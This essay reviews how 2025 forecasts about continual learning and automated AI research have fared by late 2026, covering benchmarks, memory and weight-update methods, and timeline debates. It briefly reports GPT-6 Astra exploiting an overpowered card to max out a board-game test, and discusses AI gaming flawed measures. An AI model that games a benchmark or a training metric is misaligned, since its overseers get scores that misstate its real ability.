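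*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, comes closest to the office jobs that Patel had in mind. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each consisting of five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer has to compare versions of a chip design, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, obtain security approval and write a notice for customers, using results from earlier assignments. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and passing requires satisfying every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

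The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each. In a second run, agents that failed could see which part of the checklist caused the problem and try once more. This raised the best score to 47.7%, and the median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved much more, from 27.0% to 40.2%. Even with the second attempt, Opus 5 finished all five levels in only 28 of the 120 tasks.

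These figures don't separate learning from general ability. An agent that learned nothing but had an 80% chance of passing each level it reached would pass 54% of all levels and finish a third of the tasks. The low completion rate could therefore come from ordinary errors that add up over five levels. The improvement on the second attempt doesn't isolate learning either, because it combines the effect of feedback with the effect of retrying the same assignment. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring what agents retain between tasks would take a separate run with their memory reset.

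### Learning from one research project to the next

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as well as people do. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested one small part of this in November. They gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, allowing 30 minutes for most problems. As in Continual Learning Bench, each agent worked through each series twice, once keeping its files and history and once starting fresh on every problem.

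All five found good solutions sooner when they kept their history. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led their memoryless versions by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better, by 7.6 points, while the other four ended up between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 points better.

Most of the benefit came from a faster or better start. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, submitted its first working solution 9.2 minutes earlier with its history than without it. When Qin and colleagues corrected for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent improved on that solution faster because of its earlier experience. Experience saved the agents some setup work but didn't make them better researchers more broadly.

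This is limited evidence about automated research, because the series were very short and the researchers ran most comparisons only once. The newer models also did well without memory, so they had less to gain from it. For a company running thousands of experiments, a faster start could still be worth a lot of money. But the results don't support the idea that an agent's research judgement builds up from one project to the next, as Patel thinks a person's does.

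### Newer models

The best evidence on change over time comes from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), in which models played the opening section of Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models were unlikely to have learned it in training. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement, and all scored far below an expert who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

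The models kept making the same mistakes. A player's deck also serves as their health and remaining time, so good players avoid losing cards to "fatigue". The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round this way, random play lost 3.5, and the two best models lost 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, despite having plenty of practice games. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, and a more detailed guide later helped even more. This partly supports Mowshowitz's view that better notes would improve results, but the models weren't writing such notes for themselves.

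Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with practice. It compares a model's better score in two games after eight practice games with its better score in two games without practice. In July, practice made little difference or lowered scores. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI also found that more capable models took better notes.

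The top scores are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had scored perfectly in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had access to it but did not identify its strength. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets players avoid much of the strategy the test is meant to measure.

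One game can't show how well AI would learn a job. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game versions of the test in September because the extra practice had made little difference. An outside audit in July also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. Still, the newer results weaken the case for treating the lack of learning as a fixed property of LLMs, because Opus 5.5 learned from its own notes with no change to its weights.

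An AI can learn faster than a person within a single environment. ARC-AGI-3 gives an AI unfamiliar environments and counts the actions it needs to work out what to do in each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. This result counts against the view that LLMs always need far more experience than people, though it doesn't show whether Astra would remember anything afterwards.

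### Changing the weights

Notes and histories take up context, and the model has to process them again each time. Training the lesson into the weights avoids this but can cause catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers described as early as 1989. Because the same weights support many abilities, changing them to teach something new can destroy what the network had already learned.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Jessy Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent models from forgetting old knowledge as they learn new material. It needs a model with a memory layer, which is a large table of vectors. The model uses only a few of these vectors for each token. The researchers record which entries the model uses when it processes the new material, then check how heavily it uses the same entries for ordinary pre-training text. They train only the entries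 it uses heavily for the new material but little for pre-training text, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

They taught models new facts in this way, then tested them on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the score fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights, it fell by 71%. With the new method it fell by only 11%, and the model learned just as much of the new material.

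So researchers can greatly reduce forgetting, at least for facts. Patel's editors were learning something harder to specify, such as what makes a clip interesting, and a model would have to work out the lesson before any method could store it. Continual Learning Bench hasn't yet tested systems that change their weights. Asawa believes methods that do this will be necessary in the long run, but he doubts that many of today's would do well on realistic tasks. Like Sutton, he would rather start again than add learning to existing LLMs. He wants to teach a model how to learn first and let it acquire most of its knowledge afterwards.

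### Patel's prediction for 2026

Patel predicted that 2026 would bring real progress that would be called continual learning. His precedent was in-context learning, which GPT-3 had demonstrated in 2020 and which companies were still improving. He also expected competitors to copy any advance quickly, so he didn't think the first company to make one would dominate the market.

The part about real progress has held up well. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model could improve its work by using its own notes. In tests with the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Anthropic gave no scores, so the improvement could have been small. The board-game results from October are better evidence. Several leading models had begun to benefit from practice, which also fits Patel's expectation that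 no company would stay far ahead.

In its announcement, Anthropic presented this ability as "memory" rather than continual learning. The difference matters because notes help only the agents that can read them, whereas Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" depends on a company combining what all the copies of its model learn at work. Anthropic said it would keep business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes but would not use it to train new models.

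## How the forecasts have fared, and why Patel changed his own

Douglas and Bricken predicted that AI would be able to use a computer reliably by the end of 2026, and theirs is the first of the 2025 forecasts to fall due. Patel bet against it, and with less than a month left, he looks likely to be right about the hardest jobs. But in November he moved much closer to his opponents on overall AI timelines, forecasting superintelligence by 2030.

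### Computer use and taxes

AI has become much better at operating a computer. In September, Jozefiak (2026) called OpenAI's model "a generation ahead at using my computer" in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*. He generally prefers Anthropic's models and runs his own AI agent on them, which makes his praise more credible, but this is one user's impression after about a week. Even a much better model may still make too many mistakes to be trusted with a tax return.

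Small error rates add up in tax work. If an AI has a 98% chance of handling each of 50 receipts correctly, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. It can improve those odds by checking its work, if it is good at spotting its own mistakes.

Results on other long tasks suggest that agents still fail often. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. That is fast progress on tasks of about the length at which Patel expected training to become difficult. But a competent manager would need a week for Patel's tax job, at least ten times as long, and the job includes chasing people for missing invoices. Claude Opus 5 also finished fewer than a quarter of the five-part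 office tasks in Continual Learning Exam.

None of these results comes from an actual tax return. They don't settle whether AI can now handle receipts and expense reports, as Douglas was certain it would, but they make it unlikely that an AI could reliably do Patel's week-long job by the end of December. Douglas's forecast for the full tax return, unlike Patel's 2028 bet, depended on some lab caring enough to train for it, so he could attribute a failure to the labs' lack of interest.

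### Settling the later bets

A fair test of the 2028 bet would give an AI the same logins and instructions as a new general manager, without documents that someone had already collected. The AI would pass if it filed a return that an accountant found correct and asked the owner no more questions than a manager would. It should also succeed at several businesses, since one success might only mean that the company's taxes were simple.

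To test the 2032 bet, an employer could start an AI and a person in the same job on the same day, give them the same feedback, and compare their work after six months. The AI's maker wouldn't be allowed to train it for that job beforehand. Because Patel's wording covers any white-collar work, the AI would have to keep up in jobs as different as accounting and video editing. His new forecast makes this bet almost redundant, because an AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 could presumably learn an office job.

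Patel estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away if AI progress stopped in June 2025. Progress continued, so job figures can't show whether he was right. Even a 30% fall in employment wouldn't refute him, because much better models than the ones he was judging could have caused it. A small fall would fit his estimate, but also the view that companies take years to adopt a new tool. A better test would be to keep using the models of June 2025, improve only the software and procedures around them, and see how much work they could eventually take over.

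### Slow companies or missing abilities

In December 2025 Patel wrote that blaming slow adoption was "cope", an excuse for abilities the models lacked. He borrowed an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should too. Patel thought such an AI would be even easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's entire Slack and Drive in minutes. Hiring it would also be less risky, since employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones but could start another copy of a model that had already worked well.

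The delay may also reflect the time firms need to reorganise their work around AI, as Mowshowitz expected them to do. Factories similarly gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big improvements came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and routines around many small motors.

The two explanations overlap more than Patel allowed. An immigrant can fill a job that a company has already designed for a person. If an AI does two-thirds of that job well and the rest badly, the company has to divide up the work differently and check the results. The company has to reorganise because the AI lacks some of a worker's abilities. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that current models aren't AGI, but weak evidence about how useful they will be once companies have adapted.

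Patel also pointed to the AI companies' revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thought customers would spend trillions on an AI that could do the same work. He said revenue was four orders of magnitude short. He exaggerated, since four orders of magnitude below $30 trillion is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone was earning more. Amodei told him in February 2026 that Anthropic's annual revenue had grown from about $1 billion to $9 or $10 billion during 2025. But $10 billion is only a three-thousandth of $30 trillion, so the correction barely weakens Patel's argument.

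A bigger problem is that revenue depends on price as well as ability. Patel expected competition among AI companies to stay fierce, which would tend to keep prices far below the wages of the people whose work AI does. Price can also put customers off. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model, already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. They expect AI's effects to become even more uneven across the economy, so they left government and real estate out of their benchmark and focused on fields such as chip design and finance.

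In December Patel expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. He said that in 2020 he would have been certain a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of that work, and he concluded that he had underestimated what it involves. He thought models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but were becoming more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines.

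### A test with Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI measured this gap by giving models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judging the results as it would a person's (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026). The models had to use tools and gather the context they needed. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

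Hong and her colleagues expected ordinary benchmarks to make AI models look more capable. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. AI companies also sometimes train their models for the tests.

In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of the tasks, though two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

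Most of the failures Hong describes look like failures of judgement rather than memory. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. These failures appeared within a single assignment, so a model that remembered every previous assignment might still have them.

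But employees learn judgement too. Epoch AI's staff have had months or years to learn which findings their colleagues consider important, while the models started with only what they could read. The data-centre result fits this explanation, because contractors are also outsiders, although Epoch AI may simply ask less of them. Epoch AI could test the explanation by giving the models feedback on a long series of reports and comparing them with memoryless copies, as Asawa and colleagues did. Even then, a preference for their own inferior work would make learning harder, because the models can't correct mistakes they rate as improvements.

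### Why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

Patel wrote in December 2025 that he expected AGI "in the next decade or two". On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human researchers at AI research was only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He thinks such systems would fit so much progress into a single year that AI would soon match or surpass the best human experts in every field. He expects this by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly happen in 2027. He calls this a wild claim that he didn't believe a couple of months earlier.

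AI's progress in mathematics did the most to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Two years later they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by autumn 2026 an AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In November, mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, 虎嗅网 reports. In December 2025 Patel had been sceptical that RL could produce gains on this scale, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that RL would need a million times more computing power to improve models as much as a new generation of GPT had.

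Ord has since argued that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He thinks they matter less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better and don't need to understand why the methods work. Working through large numbers of conjectures might add little to mathematical understanding, but he thinks the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable.

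His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers introduced in 2017. Douglas believes they could have invented it two years earlier, because they already had many of the ideas it combines. Patel thinks AI will be very good at finding such combinations, since it is persistent and knows many fields. But the example benefits from hindsight, because in 2015 the right combination was one of many plausible ones, and testing each would have taken time and computing power. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but a new training method may work in a small experiment and fail in a large one.

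Patel's other evidence comes from inside the AI companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought Anthropic's use of AI probably caused most of the increase, although Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes that other explanations are possible. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

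METR's finding is the most useful, because it concerns progress itself. OpenAI's figure shows how much its researchers used AI, but they could have used seven times as much without learning seven times as much from it. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models. In September, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that models writing far more code than a person can doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. He thought research still slowed down wherever models had poor judgement or couldn't check their own work.

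The speed-up that METR found is also much smaller than the one Patel predicts. He expects automated researchers to work roughly six times as fast, making as much progress in one year as the field made in the six or so years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. METR found a doubling at one company, which is still far more than the 15 to 20% that Amodei had estimated for coding models in February.

### What Patel kept

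Patel hasn't withdrawn his claim about learning on the job. On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered a reader who doubted that he used AI in a real job. He said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models were less productive because they lacked basic learning ability, and that they were still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, "but it can't be my video editor".

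AI helps Patel's editors, though it can't replace them. In an advertisement for a podcast sponsor in September, Patel said his team used an AI agent called Grok Bot to go through transcripts, suggest edits based on a file of his preferences, and pick out possible clips. A paid endorsement is poor evidence of how good the suggestions are, but the arrangement is close to what Mowshowitz recommended in 2025.

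Patel has mainly changed his mind about what has to come first. In December he dismissed the idea that AI could solve continual learning without already having it. He now thinks AI can become good enough at research while still being poor at most other work, and that its discoveries will then lead to more general models. On this view, automated researchers would solve continual learning, whereas in 2025 he treated it as something AI would need before it could transform the economy.

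The problem may be hard even for them. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, told Patel in September that some common kinds of fine-tuning cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates, according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the discussion. RL changes the weights much less, so the model keeps more of its general abilities but can't take in much new knowledge. O'Neill and the other guests expected companies to release updated models weekly, then daily and eventually hourly, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. That could happen gradually, without the single discovery that Buterin imagined.

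### Choosing what to measure

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hardest part of AI research. Before automating the work of improving a score, someone has to define a score worth improving. An AI that trains towards a flawed measure may learn to exploit the flaws without getting better at the underlying task. Wu thought most of the work of building AGI was turning vague goals into measures that AI couldn't game, and that this required the right data and practice environments.

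Patel answered that good measures already exist. The most basic is a model's loss, or average prediction error, on text it hasn't trained on. He also suggested testing how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He thinks real advances will show up on several such measures, because learning algorithms tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for images.

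OpenAI's own figures support part of this. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, published loss figures for the company's models in November, and 虎嗅网 puts them at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Once the loss fell below 0.8, models gained transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they began to steadily produce original results on open problems. Abilities have improved greatly as the loss has fallen, but researchers can't predict from the loss which abilities will come next, or tell from it whether a model has learned to edit videos the way Patel likes.

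The video-game measure is easier to exploit, as GPT-6 Astra's use of the overpowered card in Epoch AI's board-game test showed. A person had to notice the problem and decide what the test should measure, which is the kind of work Wu had in mind. According to 张, O'Neill similarly distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended science. His example was OpenAI's decision, made without an existing score to guide it, to train a model to predict large amounts of text when DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games.

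Patel cited a study he had done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating synthetic examples. Patel concluded that machine-learning researchers could make these improvements without expertise in other fields, so AI systems doing research should be able to as well.

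This answer is good for pre-training but weaker for the training that follows. In December Patel had quoted Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, on the billions of dollars companies were paying doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers. If companies still need those experts to decide what good work looks like, automating AI researchers won't remove the bottleneck Wu described.

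### How likely a very fast takeoff is

Other forecasters see the same progress but disagree about where it will lead. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agreed in October that AI would become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expected this to make experiments much easier without making models "dramatically different in nature". Schulman, in contrast, thought that within three or four years AI might surpass the best human experts at all work done on a computer.

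On 27 November, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He asked how likely it was that AI would improve itself so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10 to 20% in the conversation, which Patel summarized as about 20%. Kokotajlo put it at over 50%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much progress better algorithms can produce without more computing power. In the scenario Erdil doubts, AI researchers have a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world, but keep finding much more efficient ways to use them. Each improvement makes the researchers better, and the field makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is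 slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as learning slowly from data will then disappear fairly quickly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between them. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described much of the speed-up.

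Even Erdil's lower odds are high for an event this drastic, and both guests said the world needed a plan for it. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years after Patel's date for superintelligence. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.
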